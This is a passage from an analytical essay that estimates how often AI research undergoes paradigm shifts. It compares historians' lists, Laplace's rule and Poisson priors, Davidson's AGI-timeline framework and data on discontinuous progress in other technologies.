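- the keyword first reached three papers a year within the previous three years;
- its annual count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the two most recent yearly intervals;
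- it appeared at three or more of the five conferences;
- it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They set these thresholds with data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. A topic counted as having surged if its paper count in any year from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times its 2022 count.

| | Surged | Did not surge |
|---|---|---|
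| Flagged by the signature | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The signature flagged 71 topics, and 19 of them surged, a precision of 27%. In all, 30 topics surged, so the recall was 63%. Since 13.5% of all the topics surged, a flagged topic was about twice as likely to surge as the average topic. Still, nearly three out of four flags were false alarms, including the one for federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays on many separate devices. The signature missed interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it was too old to count as a new topic.

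The test may overstate how well the signature performs. The signature was based on five cases, including LLMs and a computer graphics technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. Both surged after 2022, so the researchers who chose the criteria already knew something about the test period. A threefold increase is also easier to reach than it sounds, because the number of papers at the five conferences grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025. A topic's paper count could therefore triple while its share of papers rose by only about a third.

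These surges are far smaller than the shifts on the working list. There were thirty in three years, so counting each one as a paradigm shift would give ten shifts a year, about 175 times the working list's rate.

### What happened to researchers' careers

Bao and Li tracked scientists rather than topics. They took 5,359 who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012 and followed their papers at those conferences until 2022. They treated 2013 as the first year of deep learning because AlexNet appeared at the end of 2012.

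The study measured how closely each scientist's papers in a given year resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. It then compared this score with the papers' citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year, adjusting for differences between individuals, years and collaborators. Before 2013, staying with old topics made no clear difference to citations. From 2013 on, each extra 10 points of similarity was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in citation rank. Researchers who stayed with their old topics still published more papers than those who moved, but their papers had less influence.

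The effect supports the idea that deep learning changed what the field valued, but it is small. The full statistical model accounts for only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. The comparison also leaves out scientists who stopped publishing at the two conferences, and the new paradigm may have hurt some of them the most. Bao and Li found that success in one year predicted lower influence in the next, which they interpret as influence passing to new people. Some of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, since a more typical year tends to follow an unusually good one.

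This design cannot count paradigm shifts, because Bao and Li chose 2013 in advance. Counting them would require testing every year as a possible break to see which ones stand out. The two conferences are also unrepresentative of the field. When Bao and Li examined 579,973 machine learning papers from a much wider range of publications, they found a weaker connection with the rise of deep learning. The leading conferences probably changed sooner than the rest of the field, so a forecaster who relies on them would date a shift before most researchers had made it.

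### How hindsight changes the count

Tracing the history of AI backwards from today's LLMs lowers the count of paradigm changes, because it leaves out methods that did not lead to LLMs. Adding expert systems and statistical learning to Alexander's five changes would bring the total to seven and raise the chance of a paradigm change within ten years from 51% to 63%. The Median Group's timeline has the same weakness, since it includes only insights that were necessary for current AI.

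A list made in hindsight can also include events that few people noticed when they happened. The multi-layer perceptron of 1967 is now considered a landmark because deep networks descend from it, but most AI researchers did not change their methods because of it. Removing it from the expanded list leaves six changes and a ten-year chance of 58%. Alexander's list therefore omits more changes than it wrongly includes.

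Whether to include dead ends depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. If the question is whether the field's methods will change, the record should count every past change, dead ends included. Someone who wants to predict lasting progress towards human-level AI can leave out shifts such as expert systems, which may have contributed little to it. But nobody in 1980 could be sure that expert systems would be a dead end, and a forecaster in 2026 can't be sure about the next shift either. A forecast based on the shorter list therefore has to allow for the chance that the next shift will not last.

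### Why recent events loom large

People remember recent events in more detail than old ones, which tends to raise the count near the present. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber asks whether the way people allocate memory to the past could alone explain why the gaps between the most notable events of the last 40,000 years seem to shrink exponentially. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) fits the events to a series in which each gap is half as long as the one before, so that history appears to converge around 2040. He advises readers to treat the list with caution.

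Alexander's landmarks show a similar pattern, with gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years after 1967. Research may have accelerated, since far more people now work on AI. But the long gap comes partly from leaving out expert systems and statistical learning, and the short ones partly from including human feedback and reasoning models, which are smaller changes than deep learning. Removing those two reduces his five changes to three and the ten-year chance from 51% to 35%.

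A forecaster can guard against this by searching the older period for equally small changes, which raises the estimated rate, or by removing the small recent entries, which lowers the rate and takes less work.

### Shifts that nobody has recognised yet

Recognition delay, the time between a shift's first publication and general agreement that it was a shift, lowers the count. Hao's article came out in January 2019, nineteen months after the transformer paper, but does not mention transformers. It suggests that the era of deep learning may soon end, because every earlier decade had its own technique. The next large change came from transformers, which are a kind of deep network.

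The article also shows how a count can include too many shifts. Hao counted reinforcement learning as a shift because it was rising quickly at the time, but its later record gives little reason to put it on the working list. A count made in 2019 could therefore have wrongly included one shift and missed another, yet still had the right total.

If recognizing a shift takes about six years, as it did between the transformer paper and the surge of 2023, then the record is complete only up to about 2020. The working list's four shifts would then cover 64 years rather than 70, and the chance of a shift within ten years would rise from 44% to 46%. Adding or removing one shift would change the estimate more.

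The delay matters more for judging the present. At the working list's rate, 0.34 shifts would begin in an average six-year period, so there is about a 29% chance that at least one has begun since 2020 without general recognition. Reasoning models are the most obvious candidate. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the number of papers with the keyword "reasoning" rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, and their signature flagged the topic for 2026–2028.

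The signature also flagged world models, the approach LeCun favours, which grew from 10 papers to 40. State space models, an alternative to the transformer whose computation grows more slowly with text length, reached 42 papers. But the signature flagged 126 topics in all. If its past precision held, about 34 of them would surge, and probably very few of those would change how most of the field works.

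### The case for the working list

Each of the four entries on the working list appears in at least two of the three short histories in the table. Dhar and Hao both include expert systems and statistical learning, and all three writers include deep learning. Dhar and Alexander include the transformer or the pre-trained models built on it, but Hao wrote too early to recognise them. Neural networks in the 1950s also appear in two histories, but they are not on the list because they were present at the start of the window and so replaced nothing within it.

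The same rule excludes the multi-layer perceptron, human feedback and reasoning models, which only Alexander lists, and the symbolic turn of the 1970s, which only Hao lists. Agreement between writers is weaker evidence than it seems, since they may all have learned the same standard history. Requiring agreement still prevents a forecaster from choosing entries to suit a conclusion.

Deep learning is the safest of the four shifts to count. It has a clear turning point in AlexNet, and both the words in abstracts and the citations of individual scientists changed afterwards. Expert systems are also reasonably safe to count, but their date is uncertain. If the shift happened in the mid-1960s, as Dhar's account implies, the gap before statistical learning grows from ten years to about twenty-five.

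The shift to statistical learning is harder to defend as a single event. It took more than a decade and had no equivalent of AlexNet, whereas the Poisson process treats each shift as instantaneous. Leaving the shift out would be worse, because AI research in 2005 plainly did not rely on the methods of 1985. Hao's decade list splits this period in two, so counting one shift is a compromise.

The transformer is the most disputable entry, because a forecaster could count it as part of deep learning and get the 35% calculated earlier. The main reason to count it separately is that pre-training changed how language researchers work. They used to build a model for each task, and now they mostly adapt or study general ones. Pre-training also brought computer vision and language research closer together. The vision conference in Khanbayov and Kurban's sample had no papers on LLMs before 2020, yet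 LLMs were among its ten most frequent topics for the whole period through 2025.

The symbolic turn around 1970 and reasoning models are the strongest candidates to add to the count. Adding the symbolic turn would require better evidence about what researchers did in the 1960s, and it will take a few more years to tell whether reasoning models belong. Adding either would raise the chance of a shift within ten years to 51%, and adding both would raise it to 58%.

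## From a count to a probability

The calculations so far assume that the true rate of paradigm shifts is 4/70 a year, but four shifts are too few to establish that. If the true rate were only 0.03 a year, a Poisson process would still produce four or more shifts in about 16% of 70-year periods. If it were 0.1 a year, four or fewer would occur in about 17% of 70-year periods. A forecaster therefore has to consider a range of rates and needs a prior to weigh them.

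### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely an event is on the next trial when its past record is all anyone knows. If it has happened on S of T trials, his rule of succession gives a chance of (S+1)/(T+2). Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, follows the rule from its beginnings with Thomas Bayes and Richard Price to its modern versions. The derivation goes as follows:

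1. Let p be the unknown chance of success on each trial. Before any trials, give every value of p between 0 and 1 the same weight. This is a uniform prior.
2. If the trials are independent, the chance of any particular sequence of S successes and T − S failures is p^S × (1 − p)^(T−S).
3. Multiply the prior by this chance to get the posterior. The weight on each value of p is now proportional to p^S × (1 − p)^(T−S).
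4. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under these weights. It equals the integral of p^(S+1) × (1 − p)^(T−S) from 0 to 1, divided by the integral of p^S × (1 − p)^(T−S).
5. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of p^a × (1 − p)^b from 0 to 1 is a!b!/(a+b+1)!. Putting this into both integrals and cancelling leaves (S+1)/(T+2).

This gives the same result as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Without them, the estimated chance of an event that had never happened would be zero, however short the record.

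If each of the 70 years on the working list is a trial, the chance of a shift next year is 5/72, or 6.9%, compared with 5.7% from dividing four by 70. For a ten-year forecast, the forecaster applies the rule again after each imagined year without a shift, and the chance of a shift falls slightly each time. The chance of ten years without a shift is (67/72) × (68/73) × … × (76/81), or 51%, so the chance of at least one shift is 49%.

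### Counting by years or by decades

Each coin toss is one trial, but a stretch of history can be divided into trials of any length, and the choice changes the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate this with an imaginary region where a seismograph has recorded no earthquakes for a decade. Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the decade as one trial, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade and a 2/3 chance of none. Her assistant Byron treats the same decade as ten yearly trials. With his method, the chance of no earthquake in the next decade is (11/12) × (12/13) × … × (20/21) = 11/21, or about 52%.

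Dividing the decade into N periods gives a probability of (N+1)/(2N+1), which falls towards 1/2 as N grows. The forecast should not depend on N, because the division does not change what happened in that decade.

Ada and Byron both use a uniform prior, but they disagree because Byron starts out expecting many more earthquakes. Before looking at the seismograph, Ada gives a quiet decade a 50% chance. Byron gives a quiet first year a 50% chance, a quiet second year a 2/3 chance if the first was quiet, and so on, which leaves only a 1/11 chance that the whole decade is quiet.

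The working list has the same problem. Four of the seven ten-year periods since 1956 contain a shift, so counting by decades gives a 5/9 chance of a shift in the next ten years. That is 56%, compared with 49% when counting by years. The estimate also depends on where each period starts. Deep learning and the transformer both fall in the 2010s, so using calendar decades would count them as a single success.

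### A rule that works in any unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil do without trials by assuming that events follow a Poisson process and putting the prior on its rate, λ. They also require that the prior stay the same whether the forecaster measures time in days, years or decades.

Only one form of prior meets this requirement. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, derives it by imagining two observers of the same process whose watches run at different speeds. If one observer's rate is λ, the other's is qλ, where q depends on the watches. Neither knows anything about the timescale of the process, so they are in the same state of knowledge and should use the same prior, f. They must also assign the same probability to the same range of physical rates, which requires f(λ) = q × f(qλ) for every q. This holds only if f is proportional to 1/λ. This prior gives equal weight to each tenfold range,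 so a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 a year is as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1.

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. For a given λ, the chance of S events in T years is proportional to λ^S × exp(−λT). This is the Poisson likelihood.
2. Multiplying it by 1/λ gives a posterior proportional to λ^(S−1) × exp(−λT). Statisticians call this curve a Gamma distribution, and its average is S/T.
3. If the rate is λ, the chance of no event in the next t years is exp(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives T^S/(T+t)^S, which simplifies to (1+t/T)^−S.
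4. The chance of at least one event is therefore 1 − (1+t/T)^−S.

Time enters the formula only as the ratio t/T, so the unit cancels out. For the working list over ten years, the chance of no shift is (80/70)^−4, or 59%, so the chance of at least one is 41%.

The formula fails when S is zero because it gives zero probability of an event over any period, however long. The 1/λ prior puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero, and a record without events does not rule them out. To get around this, Sevilla and Erdil tried applying Laplace's rule to ever finer slices of time and using a simple form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours explanations a short computer program can express. Both methods gave (1+t/T)^−1 as the probability of no event, the same as the formula gives for a record with one event.

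That imagined event is called a virtual success. If forecasters added it only when S was zero, a record with no events and a record with one would produce the same forecast. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend adding it every time, which changes the exponent from S to S+1 and raises the ten-year chance for the working list to 49%.

Adding a virtual success builds in an assumption about the rate. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (Maxwell, 2011) compares several priors for a Poisson process, and its results show that a uniform prior on the rate gives the exponent S+1. Someone who adds the virtual success therefore assumes at the outset that a rate between one and two shifts a year is as likely as a rate between zero and one. This also explains why Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 49%. As the trials become shorter, a uniform prior on the chance per trial turns into a uniform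 prior on the rate, and a year is already short compared with the gaps between shifts.

### Windows that start with an event

Sometimes the record has no natural beginning, and the forecaster starts the window at the earliest known event. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. The list they use has three, the earliest in the second century, and it is unclear how far back historians would have noticed one. In such cases the first event should not count towards S. A window chosen to start at a pandemic contains that pandemic whether pandemics are common or rare, so that pandemic is no evidence about the rate.

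Price reasoned similarly about a person new to the world who sees the sun. The first appearance shows only that such a thing is possible. For a sun that has returned once, Price put the odds at 3 to 1 that the chance of another return is above one half.

The Chilean earthquakes described earlier show how this works mathematically. The last three of magnitude 8 or more before July 2022 came in 2010, 2014 and 2015, with gaps of roughly four years and one year, followed by seven years without another. Each completed gap of g years contributes λ × exp(−λg) to the likelihood, and the unfinished seven-year gap contributes exp(−7λ). The product is λ² × exp(−12λ), so the three earthquakes count as only two events. With the 1/λ prior, the chance of no such earthquake in the next seven and a half years is (12/19.5)², or 38%, so the chance of at least one is the 62% cited earlier.

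Sevilla and Erdil left the virtual success out of that calculation. Including it, as they generally recommend, would raise the exponent to 3 and the chance of an earthquake to 77%. The difference is large because there are so few events to count.

All four shifts on the working list count because the window opens with the Dartmouth workshop, which is not one of the shifts. If a forecaster instead started the window in 1980 with expert systems, it would be 46 years long and have three shifts to count. The ten-year chance, with the virtual success included, would then be 54%. Mistakenly counting expert systems as well would raise it to 63%.

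### Ten-year probabilities

Many statisticians use the Jeffreys prior, which lies between the 1/λ prior and the uniform one. For a Poisson count it is proportional to 1/√λ. Harold Jeffreys wanted the choice of prior not to depend on which quantity someone estimates. A meteor watcher might estimate the number of meteors per hour or the average time between them, and the two priors should agree. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) recommends the Jeffreys prior for this reason. Using it amounts to adding half a virtual success, so the chance of no event has the exponent S+0.5, a result that *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) gives in more general form.

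| Method | Exponent | One shift | Four shifts | Eight shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rate, S/T | None | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| 1/λ prior | S | 13% | 41% | 66% |
| Jeffreys prior, 1/√λ | S + 0.5 | 18% | 45% | 68% |
| Uniform prior, or one virtual success | S + 1 | 23% | 49% | 70% |
| Laplace's rule, by years | None | 23% | 49% | 71% |

*Calculated chances of at least one shift in ten years, given the number of shifts in a 70-year window. The working list has four.*

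For the working list, the choice of method changes the probability by only eight percentage points. The number of shifts counted has a much larger effect. With the exponent S+1, one shift in 70 years gives 23%, four give 49% and eight give 70%. The histories compared in the previous section contain between three and seven changes, depending on whose list one uses and what one adds to it. In a 70-year window, those counts would give probabilities from 41% to 66%.

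Switching from the 1/λ prior to the uniform one raises the exponent by one, which has the same effect as counting one more shift. The choice of prior therefore changes the result by no more than one extra shift would, and historians of AI disagree about the count by more than that. The prior matters much more for rarer events. If only one shift had happened in 70 years, the uniform prior would give almost twice the chance that the 1/λ prior does.

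The plain formula's 44% is close to the middle of these estimates, so the formula was good enough for comparing lists. It is less reliable over long periods because it doesn't account for the chance that the true rate is much lower than the record suggests. The probability of going another 70 years without a shift is 1.8% if the rate is known to be 4/70 a year, but 6% with the 1/λ prior.

### How well the record pins down the rate

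The posterior also shows how uncertain the rate is. Under the Jeffreys prior, according to Maxwell, twice the expected number of events in the window follows a chi-square distribution with 2S+1 degrees of freedom. For four shifts, there are nine degrees of freedom, and 90% of the distribution lies between 3.33 and 16.92. Dividing those bounds by twice the window, or 140 years, gives a 90% interval for the rate of about 2.4% to 12% a year. This corresponds to an average gap between shifts of 8 to 42 years, and a 21% to 70% chance of a shift within ten years.

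The other priors give similar ranges, 18% to 67% for the 1/λ prior and 25% to 73% for the uniform one. All three intervals cover only uncertainty about the rate, assuming that the list is right and the rate is constant, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A forecaster can still give a single probability despite this wide interval by averaging over the possible rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 3% or 9% a year. The ten-year chance is 26% at the lower rate and 59% at the higher one, which averages to 43%. The 45% from the Jeffreys prior is the same kind of average, taken over every possible rate and weighted by the posterior.

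Averaging the chances in this example gives 43%, while using the average rate of 6% a year gives 45%. A rate above the average raises the chance by less than a rate equally far below it lowers the chance, because more of the extra shifts fall in a decade that already has one. For the same reason, the 1/λ prior gives 41% and the plain formula gives 44%, even though the average rate is 4/70 in both.

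The width of the interval affects how easily new evidence should change the forecast. A field with 40 shifts in 700 years would have ten times AI's record at the same rate. Its ten-year chance under the Jeffreys prior would be 44%, almost the same as for AI, but its 90% interval would run only from 35% to 52%. Someone betting on the next ten years could treat the two fields alike, but someone who expected to revise the forecast later should be much more willing to change the AI estimate.

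### Objections to the priors

George Boole and Johannes von Kries objected in the nineteenth century that the uniform prior treats ignorance as knowledge. With yearly trials, it implies a 50% chance of a paradigm shift in the first year and a 91% chance of at least one in the first ten, before anyone has looked at the history of AI. John Maynard Keynes showed where this kind of reasoning leads by asking whether someone who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic an even chance of being true.

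Zabell accepts much of this criticism. He concludes that possibilities are equally likely only when somebody judges them so, which makes the uniform prior an assumption like any other. The best defence of using one anyway is the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's proof that people with very different priors reach nearly the same forecast once the record is long enough. Four shifts are a short record, but they are enough to bring Ada's and Byron's methods within seven points of each other on the working list.

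De Finetti's result depends on exchangeability, which means that only the number of successes matters, not their order. This condition doesn't require history to physically resemble drawing balls from an urn, which addresses an old complaint about the comparison. It requires only that the forecaster find the same four shifts equally likely in any other arrangement of years. Whether that is reasonable for AI depends on the field's history, and no choice of prior can settle it.

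Jaynes objects that the uniform prior depends on what one chooses to measure. Someone who considers every rate equally likely cannot also consider every average gap equally likely, because the average gap is one divided by the rate. The 1/λ prior avoids this problem because it takes the same form for gaps as for rates. However, *Estimation of Upper Limits Using a Poisson Statistic* points out that the argument from the two watches works for a rate per unit of time but not for a plain expected number of events, for which the paper suggests 1/√λ.

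A rate of paradigm shifts is a rate per year, so Jaynes's argument applies in form. Its premise is harder to accept, because the two observers know nothing about the timescale, while anyone interested in AI knows that new paradigms don't arrive every hour or take a million years. This matters less than it might, since four shifts in 70 years are enough to rule out such extreme rates whatever the prior.

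Several priors are meant to represent ignorance, and choosing between them remains awkward. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, ask why two people who know equally little should get different answers from the same data. After ten successes in ten trials, Laplace's rule gives a 91.7% chance of another, while the Jeffreys prior for such trials gives 95.5%. They propose a method without a prior, based on how compatible each possible value is with the data. Its answers generally fall between the other two. They concede that the numerical differences are small, and they defend the method mainly on foundational grounds.

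A more practical response is to try several priors. *Objective Bayesian analysis of counting experiments with correlated sources of background* (2015) recommends comparing any result with that from the "reference prior", which for a Poisson process is the same as the Jeffreys prior. Maxwell provides some evidence for this choice. He calculated how often 95% intervals would contain the true expected count, for counts from 0.1 to 75. The uniform, 1/λ and Jeffreys priors all came close to 95% on average, but their worst cases were 82%, 87% and 90% respectively. This makes 45% a sensible central estimate for the working list, with 41% and 49% showing how much the estimate depends on the prior.

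These priors all assign zero probability to AI having already had its last paradigm shift. They spread their weight smoothly over the possible rates and put none on a rate of exactly zero, so under them another shift is certain eventually. Laplace's rule has a similar weakness, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) illustrate in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* with a pattern that has held ten times out of ten. The rule gives only a 50% chance that the pattern will hold all of the next eleven times, and no chance that it will hold forever.

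In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy: setting aside part of the prior for the possibility that the pattern is a universal law. Setting aside half the prior raises the chance of eleven more successes from 50% to 96%. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes how Jeffreys also reserved part of the prior for the extreme cases.

A forecaster can do something similar for AI by assigning, say, a 10% chance, after considering all the evidence, that large pre-trained transformers are the field's final paradigm. The ten-year chance of a shift then falls from 45% to 41%, and the chance that another shift ever happens falls from 100% to 90%. The forecaster cannot get that 10% from the count of past shifts, because earlier paradigms would have come and gone in the same way whether or not the present one is permanent.

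Laplace knew that his rule was meant for people with no other information. He calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, based on 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, but added that the odds would be incomparably greater for anyone who understood what causes day and night. Sevilla and Erdil give a similar warning about their own rule. When a forecaster has background knowledge, such as the record of other technologies, they prefer a prior based on that.

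## Borrowing evidence from other technologies

The rate of paradigm shifts in AI is very uncertain because it is estimated from only four shifts, and waiting for more would reduce the uncertainty slowly. Evidence from other technologies, which have longer histories, might help.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses the example of a building to show how outside evidence can improve a forecast. Someone following Lindy's Law would guess that a building that has stood for a month will stand for one more. The guess is poor because most buildings last much longer. Buildings in general are the reference class, a group of similar cases whose record helps a forecaster judge a new one. The difficulty for AI is deciding which cases are similar.

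### Davidson's framework

Davidson wanted to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and knows only how much effort and computation went into AI each year, and that AGI has not arrived. Using Laplace's rule with yearly trials, this person would estimate a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high, because ambitious projects rarely succeed as early as the rule's uniform prior implies.

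His framework has four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first attempt succeeds;
- the number of virtual successes, which determines how slowly failures change that estimate;
- the start of the regime, the date from which failures count as evidence;
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Davidson's central choices for calendar years are N = 300, v = 1 and a start in 1956. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364. Multiplying the chances of failure for the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 gives 363/379, or about a 96% chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, and so a 4.2% chance of AGI.

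In this example, 64 years of failure lowered the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that failure so far is weak evidence against AGI by 2036. Someone whose estimate is far below 5% must have expected, before anyone began work on AGI, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The number of virtual successes matters more when the first-trial probability is high. If that probability is 1/100, a century of failures lowers the annual chance to 1/110 with 10 virtual successes, 1/200 with 1, and 1/1,100 with 0.1. Davidson finds the first change too small and the last too large, and prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 varies only between 3.6% and 4.2% across that range. He recommends more virtual successes when AGI closely resembles one reference class whose members are alike, and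 fewer when several different classes seem relevant.

### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
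| Developments that transformed work and society | Two assumed in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About a 1/170 chance a year that an open one is solved | About 1/170 | Least |

*First-trial probabilities for calendar years, from Davidson.*

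The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson trusts them least because proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. The class he considers most relevant contains only successes, a problem he allows for in the cautious estimate of 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak.

The numbers in the table differ by a factor of 60, so they produce very different forecasts. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/3,000 gives 0.5%. Davidson's preferred range, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, gives 1.5% to 9%.

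The start date has less effect. Moving it to 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the central estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC lowers the estimate to 0.2%, but this gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 trials, and the estimate rises to 3.1%.

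Changing the definition of a trial can change the estimate a lot. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, or each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop one system. Both quantities were growing fast, so these definitions fit more trials into the years before 2036. The central estimate rises to 8% with researcher-years (range 2% to 15%) and to 15% with computation (range 2% to 22%).

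In his overall estimate, Davidson gives the three definitions equal weight and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight of any version under which AGI would probably have arrived by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Depending on how favourable the inputs are, the estimates range from 1% to 18% for 2036 and from 5% to 35% for 2100. Also assuming that AGI did not arrive by 2025 lowers the 2036 estimate from 8% to 4.6%.

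One variant of the model treats AGI as several independent achievements, which could include new paradigms. Surprisingly, requiring two achievements instead of one raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%. This happens because Davidson keeps the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed, and the extra requirement makes success in the early decades less likely, so more of the fixed total falls in later ones. Davidson also makes no assumption about how many achievements are still missing. A forecaster who was sure that several were missing might get a lower figure.

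### From a single event to a repeatable one

Davidson's framework estimates how long it will take for an unprecedented event to occur, and the process it models ends with the first success. Paradigm shifts, however, have already happened and can happen again.

Davidson's formula can be extended to cases where some trials have already succeeded. Setting a first-trial probability of 1/N with v virtual successes is equivalent to assuming v successes in vN imaginary trials. After S successes in T real trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is therefore (v + S)/(vN + T). This reduces to Davidson's formula when S = 0 and to Laplace's rule when v = 1 and N = 2.

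The 1/300 prior should not be used to estimate the rate of paradigm shifts, because it describes the difficulty of one extremely ambitious goal, and a field may change its methods several times on the way to such a goal. Combining it with the working list would give 5/370, or 1.4% a year, and a 13% chance of a shift within ten years. But a forecaster who held the 1/300 prior in 1956 would have put the chance of four or more shifts in the next 70 years at about one in 800. Estimating the rate of shifts requires reference classes of events that recur.

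The weight on AGI being impossible also needs a new meaning, since nobody doubts that paradigm shifts are possible. The nearest equivalent is the chance, discussed in the previous section, that the field has already had its last paradigm shift.

### Abrupt jumps in technological trends

Abrupt jumps in the performance of other technologies are one possible reference class. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of transatlantic messages. The researchers collected suspected jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then looked for historical data that could confirm them, so the trends are not a random sample.

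AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 now, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

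The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. The average rate was about one per thousand years.

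AI Impacts describes these frequencies as a loose upper bound, because trends chosen for their suspected jumps should contain more jumps than ordinary trends. The frequencies could also be too low, since the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest. The rate also depends on the method of averaging. Pooling all the years of every measure gives a rate of only about 0.0002 a year, largely because a few trends cover thousands of years with poor data.

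The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to extend the past trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But British warships had been growing along a steeper, accelerating curve, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

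Performance can jump without a paradigm shift. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. The record jumped because aeroplanes could finally fly far enough, not because engineers had just changed their methods.

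The two AI trends in the study show the opposite problem, because its method does not detect deep learning, the safest entry on the working list. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in image-recognition errors when AlexNet appeared, although it had only two earlier years of contest results for comparison. It also found none in chess program ratings between 1984 and 2018.

AI Impacts also deals separately with measures that start from zero, such as the number of Xootr scooters in the world on the first day of production. Its count would therefore leave out a new paradigm that made some task possible for the first time.

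Jumps do somewhat resemble paradigm shifts, though. Grace notes that a jump is often the start of faster progress. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. It jumped in 1987 with a new family of materials and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. A new approach followed by a steeper trend is close to what the trend test for paradigm shifts is meant to detect.

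### A survey of fifty technologies

AI Impacts looked for jumps, so its results don't show how common jumps are among technologies in general. To estimate that, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had probably had a discontinuous jump in progress, 13 might have and 18 probably had not.

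Sempere classed 12 of the jumps as big, including those in aviation, printing and transistors, which gives a rate of 24%. He then guessed that a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust jumps. That leaves four out of 50, or 8%. He warns that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many of them.

To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere set printing aside and looked at how long the other 11 technologies took to have their first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average was 88 years, which implies a rate of about 1% a year. This applies only to technologies that have a big jump at some point. Sempere estimates that about a tenth of technologies ever have a large and robust one, so the rate for a technology chosen at random is nearer 0.1% a year, about the same as AI Impacts' average. The 1% rate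 may also be too high, because the 88-year average leaves out technologies whose first big jump is still to come.

A researcher at AI Impacts objected that some of the categories, such as robotics, were much broader than others, such as condoms. A broad category contains many separate technologies, so it is likely to have had a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Counting by category therefore inflates the rate for a single technology.

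Sempere replied by dividing his list into broad and less broad categories. Big jumps were equally common in both, at 24%. Medium jumps were more common in the broad categories, at 29% compared with 10%, which he accepted as partial support for the objection. He also suggested that a broad field may attract more money and talent but be harder to improve as a whole. The equal rates for big jumps are weak evidence because the two groups had only 12 such jumps between them.

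The objection matters less for AI than for a narrow technology. The AI Impacts researcher thought it plausible that AI should itself count as a broad category, especially for advances that change the whole field, as paradigm shifts do.

### Combining the two records

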